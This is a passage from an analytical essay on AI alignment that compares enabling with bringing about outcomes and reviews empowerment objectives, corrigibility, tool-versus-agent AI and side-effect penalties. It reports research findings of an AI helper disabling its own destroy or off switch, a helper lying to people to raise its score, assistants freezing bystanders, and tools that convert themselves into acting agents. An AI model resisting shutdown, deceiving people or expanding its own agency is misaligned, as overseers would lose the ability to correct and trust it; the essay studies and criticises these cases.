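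Turner distinguishes non-obstruction from correctability. A machine that hurts one random person each day but never stops anyone from switching it off is correctable but not benign. A system might also leave people better able to pursue every goal in the set and then ignore all further instructions. Turner still wants correctability because people can't easily know in advance whether a system will obstruct them. This argument holds only if people can act in time, since a fast enough system could do its damage before anyone switched it off.

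In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) analyse non-obstruction and a variant of corrigibility they call shutdown instructability. They describe corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions without influencing the overseer inappropriately. They prove that a shutdown instructable system shuts down when appropriate, preserves human autonomy and avoids harming its user.

### Helpers that do not know the goal

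Researchers have built helpers that try to increase a person's control without knowing what she wants, and one of their experiments resembles the corridor case. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), a simulated robot and human share a small grid world, with a locked door between the human and her goal. The robot did not know which square she wanted, so it treated every open square as a possible goal and learned to increase a measure of how many she could reach. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of her way.

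The most interesting part is that the robot stepped aside without a separate instruction to do so. Standing in the doorway would have left the human with as few reachable squares as the lock did. But the test used only one layout and didn't compare the approach with any other, so it shows only that the approach can work.

Larger tests do have baselines. An early method, *AvE* (2020), added a measure of the human's empowerment to the assistant's training signal. It estimated empowerment roughly, from how widely the final states vary when the human acts at random. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) replaced this estimate with "effective empowerment", the mutual information between what the human actually does and what happens later. This measure omits the maximum in Klyubin's formula, so it depends on the human's habits as well as her situation.

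The 2024 paper tested both methods in a grid world where the assistant moves blocks out of a simulated human's way. With two blocks, the methods did about equally well, although the newer one learned more slowly. In the harder versions, with up to ten blocks, the older method did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

The paper also used Overcooked, a game in which two players share a kitchen. A program trained to imitate people took the place of the human player. The table gives average rewards.

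| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the human's reward | *AvE* | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Effective empowerment performed best in all three kitchens. Its advantage over inferring the reward is less impressive than it looks, though, because that baseline did no better than random behaviour in the ring and much worse in the cramped room, which suggests that it failed to infer the goal correctly.

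In the ring kitchen, the assistant waited for the human to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, even though filling a second, nearly full pot would have finished a dish sooner. By following the human's lead, the assistant gave her action more influence over what happened next.

A theorem in the same paper connects effective empowerment to what the human gets. If the assistant looks far enough ahead,

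√(effective empowerment) ≤ constant × the human's average reward

High effective empowerment therefore guarantees a fairly high reward on average. The proof assumes that the human's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states and that every state is reachable. The first assumption is strong because in a kitchen, for example, most differences between states don't matter to any cook.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to programming assistants built on language models. They reasoned that someone typing predictable code has little influence over how the program turns out, so the assistant should write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. To find these points, they used a language model to estimate how likely each continuation was in existing programs. They then trained the assistant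 on the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold.

They tested it on 554 programming problems with a second language model playing the human. The simulated programmer's success rate was on average 192% higher with assistants trained this way than with assistants trained on the same programs without the stopping rule. The model playing the human had also written the training programs, which may have made its next lines unusually easy to predict.

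The human study had 18 participants. Each worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. The comparison assistant was the same language model without the extra training, limited to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per suggestion.

| | Trained to empower | Untrained, 20-token limit |
|---|---|---|
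| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Participants also tended to find the trained assistant's suggestions more relevant, but the difference was not statistically significant. People may simply like an assistant that interrupts less. In the simulations, however, an untrained assistant limited to 10 tokens had almost as many suggestions accepted as the trained one with two of the three models and still produced fewer correct programs, so brevity doesn't fully explain the trained assistant's advantage.

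This assistant both brings things about and leaves things open. In the corridor, it would be like Al carrying Bea past the blank stretch of wall and putting her down in front of the doors. She could have walked there, so by the tree definition he enables nothing new unless she was short of time. He does bring about her arrival at the doors, but she was going there anyway.

### Bits that are no use to anyone

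A helper that maximises Bea's empowerment is still optimising, and the outcome it aims at is a number. This matters because the number can diverge widely from her freedom, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show.

In one example, a human has four possible goals and three moves. The helper can either connect a board of seven switches unrelated to any goal or make the four goals reachable. With the board connected, she can flip one switch or none at each move, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 paths, or 9 bits. With the goals reachable, she can go to one of the four at any of the three moves, or never go, which gives 13 paths, or 3.70 bits. A helper that maximises empowerment will therefore connect the board and leave her unable to reach any goal. The gap grows without limit as switches are added.

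Counting only the final state doesn't solve the problem. Three moves can leave the board in any of 64 patterns, which is 6 bits, while the human with access to the goals can finish in only five places, which is 2.32 bits. When actions have deterministic effects, empowerment is the logarithm of a count, so it has the same problem that economists found with counting options. If Al locked all the good rooms and gave Bea a large panel of light switches, her empowerment could be high even though she couldn't enter any of those rooms.

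Control can also be useless because it leads to the wrong places. Suppose Al opens every door but swaps the nameplates, so that Bea always walks into a room she did not want. Her actions still determine which room she enters, so she still has 3 bits of control. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a similar result about the information that a person's path carries about her goal. In their two-goal example, the path carries 0.9 bits both when the controls work properly and she succeeds 90% of the time, and when somebody has swapped them and she never succeeds. Bea might work out the new arrangement with several tries, but with one try her 3 bits are no help.

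These examples are deliberately extreme. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of 50 situations each, in which every outcome was a possible goal and nobody had swapped anything. They ranked the situations in each environment by empowerment and by a score that rises with the person's ability to attain her goals. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order. So even in favourable conditions, a helper that maximised one measure would often miss the situation that was best on the other.

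Benson-Tilsen's criterion handles the switchboard example better than the formula does, because he wrote about making things more *useful*, and the switches are useless to everyone in the example. But usefulness depends on goals, so someone has to list the goals that count, as with the generality criterion.

### Counting goals that Bea could attain

Heitzig and Potham accept this and build goals into the measure. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), they define a person's power as

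power = log₂ of the sum over goals g of C(g)^ζ

C(g) is the probability that she would attain g if she pursued it, discounted for delay. It depends on a model of how she behaves, including her mistakes. The exponent ζ is greater than 1 (the recommended value is 2), so two reliable options count for more than four unreliable ones. The switchboard and the swapped nameplates both score badly because neither lets her attain what she pursues.

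The next table applies the formula to the corridor, with each room as a possible goal, ζ = 2 and no discount.

| What Al does | Power if Bea picks the room she wants | Power if Bea picks at random |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | 1 | −1 |
| Unlocks every door | 3 | −3 |
| Unlocks door 1 only | 1.58 | −1.58 |
| Carries Bea into room 1 | 0 | 0 |

The figures match Bea's empowerment if she is competent. But if she picks at random, Al maximises her "power" by shutting her in a room. She then has no control in any of the four cases, but the formula scores a certain outcome higher than an uncertain one. A helper that had concluded, rightly or wrongly, that people choose at random would therefore have a reason to choose for them.

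Most people are better at choosing than that, and for them power is highest with a limited number of options. Suppose Bea is five times as likely to open the door she wants as any other particular door. She gets the right room 83% of the time with two doors open, 63% with four and 42% with eight. Her power is 0.47 bits with two doors, 0.64 with four and 0.47 with eight. If two doors are already open, Al should therefore open two more and stop to maximise her power.

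Heitzig and Potham present this as an advantage over maximising empowerment, which would give people as many options as possible. But the formula treats all goals alike, so it doesn't matter to Al which four doors are open. He may leave room 1 locked even if it is the only room Bea wants to enter.

They suggest a compromise in which the helper gradually learns what a person tends to want and gives those goals more weight. They also expect such a helper to provide information and teach skills, which would help Bea choose better instead of reducing her options, but they call this an intuition and have not proved it.

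A helper may also produce options that only it can use. Heitzig and Potham imagine a robot that does research and tells people what it finds, but some of the findings make sense only to the robot. The robot's power could then grow faster than human power. Heitzig and Potham think it debatable whether this is a problem as long as human power grows too. It is harmless only if the robot and humans never come into conflict, and a definition of human power can't guarantee that.

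False beliefs can raise the score as well. Suppose two neighbours would each help repair a shared road only if they expected the other to help, and both are going to refuse. A helper could lie to each that the other will help, and the road might get repaired. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their robot might mislead people about one another in cases like this, and suggest a penalty for any gap between what people believe and how others will behave.

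### When Bea wants fewer options

People often want to make choices that reduce their future options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a couple deciding to have a child, which will leave them with far fewer places to go on holiday. Nobody wants an assistant that discourages them for that reason. If Bea wants to enter room 1 and bolt the door permanently, a helper that maximises her future options has a reason to delay helping her.

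Heitzig and Potham reply that their robot would eventually obey, though it might ask for confirmation first, because a person whose orders never take effect can't attain the goals behind them. In their model, if a person makes a mistake 10% of the time and discounts each step of delay by 1%, the best arrangement is for the robot to act after she has given the order and confirmed it once. But the model assumes that the robot has already committed itself to obeying a confirmed order, which leaves open the hard question of whether a helper would make that commitment when the order is to close off almost everything.

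They argue that it often would, because people can plan better when they know how a robot will respond, so a binding promise increases what those people can attain. They also have the robot maximise only "softly", choosing higher-scoring actions more often but not always the highest. This should limit the damage if the measure leaves out something important. It seems a sensible precaution, but it makes a bad action less likely only when that action already scores below the alternatives.

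They also mention using the measure as a limit on a helper with some other task, for example by forbidding it to let human power fall. This is closer to non-obstruction, and it removes the incentive to pile up options that nobody asked for. They warn that such a limit may be impossible to satisfy, because people sometimes lose options whatever a helper does.

### Other people in the corridor

The discussion so far has concerned one person's control. Suppose Carl is also in the corridor, and Al clears Bea's way by pushing a heavy trunk in front of Carl's door. Bea's empowerment rises and Carl's falls, but a helper that measures only Bea's will not detect Carl's loss.

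Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested how often this happens. They generated small grid worlds containing a user, a bystander, an assistant, walls and movable boxes. The assistant learned either to maximise the user's effective empowerment over three steps or to infer the user's goal and help with it. They compared the bystander's empowerment with its level when the assistant acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander was less empowered, with 100 layouts for each set of abilities.

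| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Sometimes the assistant occupied the square the bystander was trying to reach. The 96% came from assistants that froze the bystander whenever it came near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The assistants that maximised empowerment had less reason to freeze the bystander, because their calculations already treated its movements as random.

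Maximising the user's options was no worse for the bystander than inferring her goal, and much better when the assistant was powerful. It still left the bystander worse off in at least a quarter of the layouts.

Yang and colleagues measure these rates against an assistant that acts at random, so the rates combine cases where the assistant took options away with cases where it failed to provide them. Non-obstruction would forbid only the first kind. The second kind occurs in one layout where a box traps the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant never moves it because doing so wouldn't help the user. An assistant that moves boxes at random sometimes frees the bystander, so Yang and colleagues count this as disempowerment by omission, even though the bystander has lost nothing compared with having no assistant.

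Among 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander, adding the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective increased that empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly. Yang and colleagues gave both people equal weight and concede that no weighting is obviously correct. The method also requires the assistant to know what every bystander is able to do, which is unrealistic on a busy street.

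Heitzig and Potham build a preference for equality into their measure. If I(h) is the power of person h, then

total power = −log₂ of the sum over people h of 2^(−ξ·I(h))

A larger ξ gives more protection to people with little power. With ξ = 1, no gain to a single other person who also had two options can make up for taking away someone's last choice between two options, but large gains to two such people could. Protecting that person against the gains of a thousand others would take a ξ of about 10. The formula also doesn't specify who counts as a person, which Heitzig and Potham expect to become a difficulty when the helper affects large populations.

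Someone could still build a helper for the wrong person, or an agent with the opposite aim. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* warns that a programmer could change one sign in its method and use it to minimise someone's empowerment, such as a political opponent's.

### Depending on the helper

Al can give Bea access through every door in the corridor either by unlocking them all and leaving, or by standing by with his keys and opening whichever door she asks for. She has 3 bits of empowerment either way. If Al then falls ill, she still has 3 bits in the first case but only 1 in the second. A measure of control captures this difference only if it covers a long enough period and accounts for the helper's possible absence.

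Dependence also gives the helper a reason to protect itself. Heitzig and Potham (2026) analyse a robot that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. The human can achieve more with the robot's help than without it. For most settings of the model, the robot disables the destroy button, because losing the robot would permanently reduce her power. It leaves the pause button working unless it expects her to press either button too often, or unless its help makes too large a difference to her.

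This is a serious problem for the hope that widening options will produce corrigibility. The more a person relies on such a helper, the stronger its reason to stop her from switching it off. She loses the option of doing without it, but that loss is outweighed under the measure. By contrast, a helper that disabled its own off switch would fail the non-obstruction test for any goal that she could pursue better without it.

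Heitzig and Potham answer that the robot disables an off switch only when doing so increases human power as they measure it, so it is unclear whether the behaviour is undesirable. That reply is weak because an off switch is most valuable when the measure, or the robot's estimate of it, is wrong, and the robot uses that same estimate to decide whether to keep the switch.

Their other suggestion is better. The designers could make the robot plan as though it had a small chance of breaking down and acting at random, or even of turning into an agent that tries to minimise human power. It would then have a reason to leave people able to manage without it. Al would hand Bea the keys, since he loses nothing by it and it protects her if he goes wrong. If he could only teach her to pick locks, and the lessons took a year, he might not do it if the assumed chance of failure were very small.

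## Planning without acting, and the order and reversibility of effects

A robot that fetches a key and unlocks a door has to act to help. Another kind of helper could make a plan, hand it over and leave every action to somebody else. This seems the easiest case in which to separate enabling an outcome from bringing it about, because a programmer may be able to turn one into the other by deleting a single line of code.

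### A search with one line that acts

In *Steering systems* (2023), Max H, who writes about AI alignment, sketched a program that searches for actions leading to a state of the world with a high enough score. It has four parts, and each could be a neural network, a conventional program or a person:

- The action set contains whatever the system can do at the start. In the example, it can do anything that a program can do with a web browser.
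- The world model takes a state and an action, and predicts the next state and the actions that will then be available.
- The evaluation function gives each state a score.
- The pruning heuristic picks out the few actions worth exploring from each state.

A few lines of code join the parts together. The program stops if the current state's score exceeds a target. Otherwise, the pruning heuristic proposes some actions. For each one, the program executes the action, observes what happens, passes the observation to the world model to get the next state, and repeats the procedure from there. The possible futures form a tree, which the heuristic keeps small. A person doing the heuristic's job might list ten promising plans, follow each for several steps, and drop the ones going badly.

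Max H meant the sketch as a warning that somebody could make a dangerous system by joining harmless parts. Training the language model GPT-4 took hundreds of engineers and millions of dollars, but a single developer can write a script that makes such a model behave like an agent.

The program does not strictly need the line that executes actions, because the world model can predict the next state without an observation. In a comment under Benson-Tilsen's essay, Max H wrote that the program brings things about by default, but that without this line it would be more like an enabler and could store sequences of actions for possible later use. Max H considers the distinction between bringing things about and enabling them real and useful, but qualifies the example in two ways.

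The first concerns accuracy. With a perfect world model, perfect pruning and unlimited computing power, the program might find the same states with or without the line. A realistic version that never acts becomes much less accurate deep in the tree, because nothing corrects its mistakes. Suppose each prediction is right 95% of the time and one wrong prediction ruins the plan. A 10-step plan then works about 60% of the time, and a 50-step plan about 8%. Max H could probably write a script that orders something from Amazon and works the first time without testing, but doubts being able to do much more.

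So good preparation often requires some action. But acting during a search has its own drawbacks, which Max H discusses in a follow-up, *Paying the corrigibility tax* (2023). An action may be slow, expensive or irreversible, and may interfere with other branches of the search. Al can imagine carrying Bea into each of the eight rooms, but if he shuts her in room 1 to see how she likes it, that ends his search for a room for her.

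The other qualification is that designers could block only the actions that are irreversible or have large effects, instead of every action. As they lift these restrictions, the system moves back towards bringing outcomes about. The follow-up also suggests using the world model to predict, before each action, what would happen if the system took that action and then did nothing more. The system would go ahead only if the predicted result was acceptable.

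This continuum doesn't undermine the distinction, because the system still either executes a given action or leaves it to someone else. But it does make partial restrictions hard to design. A comment under the follow-up describes a system that writes a program on a website. Writing the program changes a few kilobytes on a server, but it also gives the system a new available action, running the program. A limit on how much each action changes the world therefore doesn't limit what the system will be able to do next.

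### Whether a finished plan has already done the work

Benson-Tilsen's objection that enabling is "just hypothetical actualization" looks strong for this program. Even without the line that acts, the program can compare branches, reject most of them and choose one sequence of actions, which somebody would then only have to carry out.

Suppose the six locked doors have keypads, and Al works out the codes at home without touching anything. A six-digit code is one of a million, so finding it takes about 20 bits of selection. If he gives Bea only the code for door 1, she can choose among rooms 1, 7 and 8. Her choice adds at most 1.58 bits, so Al has done nearly all the selecting before she enters the corridor.

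*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a reconstructed conversation with the AI researcher John Wentworth, applies similar reasoning to a system that only writes plans. If someone asks it for a way to cure cancer, the hard part is choosing the plan, not acting on it. Most possible plans fail. Wentworth argues that most of the plans that would work involve acquiring power, usually in ways unfriendly to human values. A person could try to read the plans and reject the bad ones, but she would have to recognise them and might have to read a great many before finding a good one.

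A commenter replies that the same argument would apply to beating a grandmaster at chess, where it clearly fails. Chess programs search through enormous numbers of moves and find excellent plans without seeking power. Others answer that chess programs are safe because their designers can describe every legal move in advance, which nobody can do for medicine. They are probably right that chess is a special case, but chess still shows that powerful selection isn't dangerous in every domain.

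The objection is correct that a plan can contain most of the selection, but it treats selecting a method as selecting a result. If Al gives Bea all six codes, he has done about 120 bits of selection, none of which favours one of the six rooms over another. She can end up in only one room, so at least 100 of those bits go unused. He can't have hypothetically brought about all six results, because no two can happen together. If he gives her only one code, the objection is stronger, because he has also chosen which room to add to her options.

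Calling a plan "hypothetical" also leaves open who carries it out. If Al sends Bea the door code, she decides whether to type it. If he sends it to a machine that types in whatever it receives, he causes the door to open, although he never touches the keypad. Deleting the line that carries out plans therefore turns a planner into an enabler only if its plans go to someone who can refuse them, rather than to another program that executes every plan it receives.

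### Systems that only advise

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised a charity that worked on the risks of AI. He argued that advanced AI could and should leave the acting to people, as Google Maps does when it scores possible routes, displays the best one and lets the driver ignore it.

Karnofsky described two kinds of AI that both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the existing data. An "agent" then executes that action, while a "tool" summarises the calculation for its user, including the action's likely effects and other actions that scored well. He expected a tool to be far safer because it would have no reason to trick anybody. If it needed more data, it could explain what to collect and why. People could then supply the feedback that a long plan needs,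 though they would have to carry out the plan a few steps at a time.

The other actions on the tool's list don't necessarily give its user a choice of results. Three routes to the airport are alternatives only for someone who wants to go there, whereas a map shows how to reach many places, so its user can choose the destination. Even without the line that acts, the program in *Steering systems* would leave most outcomes unmapped, because its pruning heuristic uses the evaluation function to decide which branches to explore, and the search stops once a state scores highly enough. A designer would have to change how it searches to make it map the rest.

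Giving someone a single plan does not steer them if they chose the destination, as a taxi passenger does. Someone who provides a map can also steer its user by leaving places out. If Al leaves room 5 off a list that Bea believes is complete, she may never try that door.

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied that systems which only advise will lose out to systems that act. If a person's approval takes up half the time needed for each decision, a faster machine can at most double the speed at which the two work together. Gwern gives the example of "advanced chess", in which people compete with the help of chess programs. At first the players chose most of the moves and used the programs to check for blunders. Later they mainly picked among the programs' suggestions, and eventually human mistakes, including misplaced mouse clicks, decided many games.

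Gwern also argues that acting makes a system better at thinking. A system that chooses which data to gather learns more efficiently than one given a fixed set. An agent can also choose not to act when acting doesn't help, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool. The economic prediction has held up. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book on AI risk, observes that AI companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because their users want it. But these arguments concern which kind of system people will build. They give no reason to think that advising and acting are the same, and they depend on the two being different.

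Gwern's third observation challenges the distinction more directly. People ask for directions because they intend to follow them, so a popular navigation service changes the traffic. It can make congestion worse for everyone by giving each driver the route that is best for that driver alone. Each driver is free to ignore the advice, but whoever runs the service can predict that most won't, and so can predict the resulting traffic jam.

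The advice may also be to stop using the system as an adviser. *Tools want to become agents* gives the example of asking a tool for the best plan that uses only its owner's resources. The tool is one of those resources and may be the most capable, so the best plan may be to let it act, perhaps starting by restoring the deleted line.

Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed in 2021 about how much restricting an AI to intellectual problems would reduce the danger. Ngo thought such work seemed less dangerous than pursuing outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky replied that every output of an AI has effects in the world, whatever its designers call it. That is true, but most of an output's effects can depend on what its readers decide to do, as with a railway timetable.

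*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" meant to deal with influence of this kind. It has two main parts. One generates theories to explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Its designers would train it to explain the world, including what people do, instead of imitating or pleasing people. They also expect to use its predictions to design experiments, so it could help choose new data without being an agent.

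Bengio and colleagues note that a forecast can change the outcome it predicts, as when a predicted election result changes how people vote. They suggest asking the system about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no effect on anything else. This is valuable because it removes an incentive to influence people, since doing so can't make the system's answers more accurate. But people in the real world will still hear the answers and can be influenced by them. For example, a forecast that a road will be clear may be correct if nobody hears it, but wrong if ten thousand drivers hear it and choose that road. As a further precaution, another copy of the system could withhold answers whose influence would break ethical guidelines.

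They also propose using a Scientist AI as a guardrail for other AI systems. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action will cause harm, and block the action if the risk exceeded a limit set by people. For example, if a door opens only when the estimated risk is below 1%, an estimate of 2% keeps it shut without anyone reviewing it. By the tree definition, the guardrail brings it about that the door stays shut. The same estimate would be merely advice if it went to a person who could open the door anyway.

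### Work in a more abstract domain

Planners usually work with symbols, and Benson-Tilsen suggests that this may be what makes them enablers. On this criterion, enabling means bringing things about in a domain more abstract than the eventual result. For example, an architect alters a drawing, and months later a builder alters a building site. Abstract work so often enables because it leaves out many details that someone still has to decide, such as how the builder will mix the mortar.

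But abstract work can also settle a concrete result. Suppose an engineer edits a formula in the software that controls a dam, and that night the gates open automatically and water covers the valley. She worked only with symbols, but after her edit nobody had a further choice to make before the flood. The criterion also fails for concrete acts that enable, because Al enables Bea by turning a key, which is no more abstract than walking through a door.

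The details a plan leaves out may also not be the ones that matter. If a general orders an attack on a town and lets his officers choose the road, they have plenty to decide, but their choice makes little difference to the people in the town.

### Work that comes earlier

Benson-Tilsen calls another criterion "generatorwardness". By this criterion, enabling a result would mean bringing about something close to the result's "core generator", the source it comes from. He also describes this as acting earlier in logical time, which is roughly the order in which things depend on one another and can differ from clock order. A speed cuber's planning comes before her solution in logical time because the solution depends on it.

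He also mentions that the bits of optimisation that go into a result might be partially ordered, meaning that some bits come before others but some pairs have no order. For example, Al can find the code for door 1 before or after he finds the code for door 2, but Bea can't type either code until she has it.

Setting a timed trap also comes early. Suppose that at noon Al sets a timer, which nobody can stop, to lock the door of room 7 at midnight, when Bea will be asleep inside. He has plainly brought about her being locked in, since nothing anybody does between noon and midnight will make a difference. But by this criterion he has only enabled it, whether we go by the clock or by logical time, because he acts twelve hours earlier and the result depends on his act more than on anything that happens later.

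In cases that are clearly enabling, the work can also come before or after the chooser forms a preference. Al might find all the codes before Bea has thought about where to go, or she might ask for room 5 and wait while he finds that code. In both cases she can still walk past the door once she has the code. The criterion seems plausible because the tree definition does require the enabler to act before the chooser, but acting early isn't enough if there is no later decision.

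### Work that is easier to undo

Benson-Tilsen suggests that bringing something about is "maybe" harder to undo than enabling it. A locksmith who unlocks a shop can lock it again before anyone goes in, but if a thief has gone in and melted down the silver, nobody can restore the silver.

Enabling an outcome can be harder to undo than bringing one about. If someone moves a cup across a table, anybody can put it back. A scientist who publishes a discovery only enables others to use it, but she can't withdraw it once they have read it. The same may be true when both acts concern the same result. If Al tells Bea the code for room 1 and she goes in, she can walk out in a few seconds, but he can't make her forget the code.

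Researchers have given reversibility a more exact form because they want AI systems to avoid unnecessary damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of a robot that has to cross a room quickly and would break a vase on the shortest route. They subtract a penalty from its reward:

total reward = reward for the task − β × penalty

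The number β sets how much the penalty matters. It should be large enough to make the robot walk round the vase, but small enough to let a cooking robot break eggs for an omelette.

A simple penalty could depend on whether the robot can restore things to a baseline, such as how they were at the start. But the penalty would then reach its maximum after a single irreversible act, so the robot would have no reason to stop at one broken vase instead of a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare how many states remain within reach. They define the reachability R(x; y) as the highest average of γ^N that any course of action achieves, where N is the number of steps from state x to state y and γ is a discount for delay. Without a discount, R(x; y) is the best possible chance of ever getting from x to y. The relative reachability penalty is then

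penalty = average over all states y of max(R(baseline; y) − R(current; y), 0)

A state adds to the penalty only if it has become harder to reach than it would have been from the baseline. Taking the maximum with zero prevents gains in the reachability of some states from cancelling losses in others. Krakovna and colleagues also tested a version that takes the absolute difference, which penalises gains as well as losses.

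The table shows the results of both versions for the corridor. The states are Bea's eight possible rooms, the baseline is waiting, and there is no discount for delay.

| What Al does | Penalty for losses only | Penalty for gains and losses |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | 0 | 0 |
| Unlocks every door | 0 | 0.75 |
| Unlocks door 1 only | 0 | 0.125 |
| Carries Bea into room 1 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

The version that counts only losses separates unlocking doors from carrying Bea, which leaves her unable to reach rooms 7 and 8. It also penalises some losses that don't change empowerment. If Al opens room 1 and bricks up room 7, Bea still has two rooms to choose from and 1 bit of empowerment, but the penalty is 0.125. However, it gives unlocking every door the same penalty as doing nothing, so it can identify harmless acts but not enabling ones.

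These figures are based on what Bea can reach, whereas R in the original formula is based on what the penalised agent can reach. If Al can unlock room 1 at any time and carry Bea somewhere else, then carrying her in is fully reversible for him and incurs no penalty, even though she can't undo it herself. An enabler may be able to easily undo an act that the chooser can't, so a criterion based on reversibility has to specify who would undo the act.

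The choice of baseline matters too. Krakovna and colleagues tested several baselines in small grid worlds. In one world, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. When the baseline was the starting state, agents with the relative reachability penalty took the dish off the belt, because they could never restore the sushi once the customer had eaten it.

In another, an agent earned a reward for saving a vase from the end of a belt. The baseline was what would have happened if the agent had never acted, in which case the vase would have broken. With a discount for delay, the agent saved the vase, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt to break.

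To prevent both kinds of behaviour, they compared each action with doing nothing for that one step. This creates a difficulty like the timed trap. When an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact, and by the time it breaks, the damage is already part of the baseline for the next comparison. They therefore predicted what would follow from each of the two states if the agent did nothing more, and compared reachability along both futures.

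The prediction assumes that the agent stops acting while everyone else carries on. If Al unlocks a door and the model predicts that Bea will go in and smash a vase, his penalty includes the vase, just as it would if he had put the vase on a conveyor belt that would break it. The measure treats these cases alike, even though the first depends on Bea's choice. This is probably an advantage for a designer who wants to prevent damage, but it means the penalty can't define enabling.

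Another test gave the agent a chance to disable its own off switch. When the baseline was never having acted, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while agents also penalised for gains left it alone. But penalising gains has a serious drawback. In the corridor, it makes the penalty for unlocking every door twice as large as the penalty for carrying Bea into room 1. Krakovna and colleagues also warn that penalising gains can hinder desirable changes.

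Their exact method works only in very small worlds. Even a baseline of doing nothing for one step can give the wrong penalty. If a robot is driving on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash. Spilling coffee is no worse than a crash, so the robot receives no penalty for it.

Later work considered tasks instead of states. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) gives an agent an extra reward for preserving its ability to perform tasks it might receive later. This discourages side effects even when the present task requires something irreversible, and it doesn't give the agent an incentive to interfere with changes it did not cause. The paper leaves open how to extend that result to environments that involve chance, whether the method creates other bad incentives, and how to choose the future tasks, though it suggests learning them from human feedback.

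Basing the penalty on tasks gives a more sensible result for a published discovery. Publication can't be undone, so it puts every state in which nobody knows the discovery out of reach, and relative reachability could penalise it heavily if the states include what people know. A task-based penalty for publishing an account of chromatic dispersion would be almost zero, since hardly any task requires lens makers to be ignorant of it. The penalty for publishing instructions for making a dangerous virus could be large if the list of tasks includes keeping people safe from epidemics.

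## Whether minds prepare and act with separate processes

The tree definition can't explain why inspecting a cube feels like preparation when taking a step does not. Perhaps the cuber works out the turns with one set of skills and makes them with another, whereas the walker uses the same skills for every step. Benson-Tilsen proposes a criterion that would capture this difference. He supposes that we can divide mental activity into areas, which he calls micro-realms. Enabling a goal in one micro-realm would then mean bringing something about in another that makes the goal easier to achieve.

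### Dividing a mind into areas

The term comes from *Are there cognitive realms?*, an essay Benson-Tilsen (2022) finished six weeks earlier. He asks whether there are radically different ways of thinking, each with no limit on what it could come to understand or achieve, and calls such a way of thinking a realm. A micro-realm is similar but bounded. It covers everything a mind uses to deal with some abstract subject, including the subject matter, the mental faculties and the systematic ways of thinking about it. Doing mathematics might be a micro-realm, because it has its own subject matter and many standard mental operations, and people who do it retrain their thinking to suit it.

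Thinking would then consist of passing questions and tasks between micro-realms, working on them there, and passing the answers on. He compares this loosely to the Nelson–Oppen method, which combines computer programs that each reason about one subject. For example, an arithmetic program can deduce x = y from x ≤ y and y ≤ x. It passes this equation to a program that handles functions but not arithmetic, which can then derive f(x) = f(y).

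For Benson-Tilsen, enabling is *pure* only if the activity brings things about only within its own micro-realm and only makes things possible for other micro-realms. Suppose a woman sailing alone uses trigonometry to work out her position. She brings about a solution in mathematics, which makes it easier for her to steer into port. If she lets go of the tiller while she calculates and the boat swings round, she has also changed its course, so her calculating is not pure enabling.

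Taken literally, the condition would rule out everything, because making a steering goal easier to achieve itself affects steering. We can avoid this by distinguishing an outcome from the ability to ensure it. Her calculation changes which ports she can knowingly reach, but it doesn't determine which one she goes to. On this reading, the condition resembles the definition of enabling for Al and Bea, but applied to two areas of one mind instead of two people.

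However, Bea can refuse to walk through a door, while one area of a mind may be unable to refuse what another passes to it. A fluent typist thinks of a word and her fingers type it without any further decision. Choosing words and hitting keys are plausibly different micro-realms, yet her choice of word settles what appears on the page. Work in a separate micro-realm therefore counts as enabling only if something remains to be decided afterwards.

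The criterion also depends on how finely we divide the mind. A mathematician who proves a minor result in algebra for use in a bigger proof in geometry seems to be preparing. She is enabling if algebra and geometry are separate micro-realms, but merely making progress, like the walker, if mathematics is a single micro-realm. Benson-Tilsen gives no rule for dividing the mind into micro-realms, and he is not sure that the idea of a micro-realm "carves much of anything at its joints". So the criterion explains the cuber only if there is independent evidence that minds have such divisions.

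### A cortex with no goals of its own

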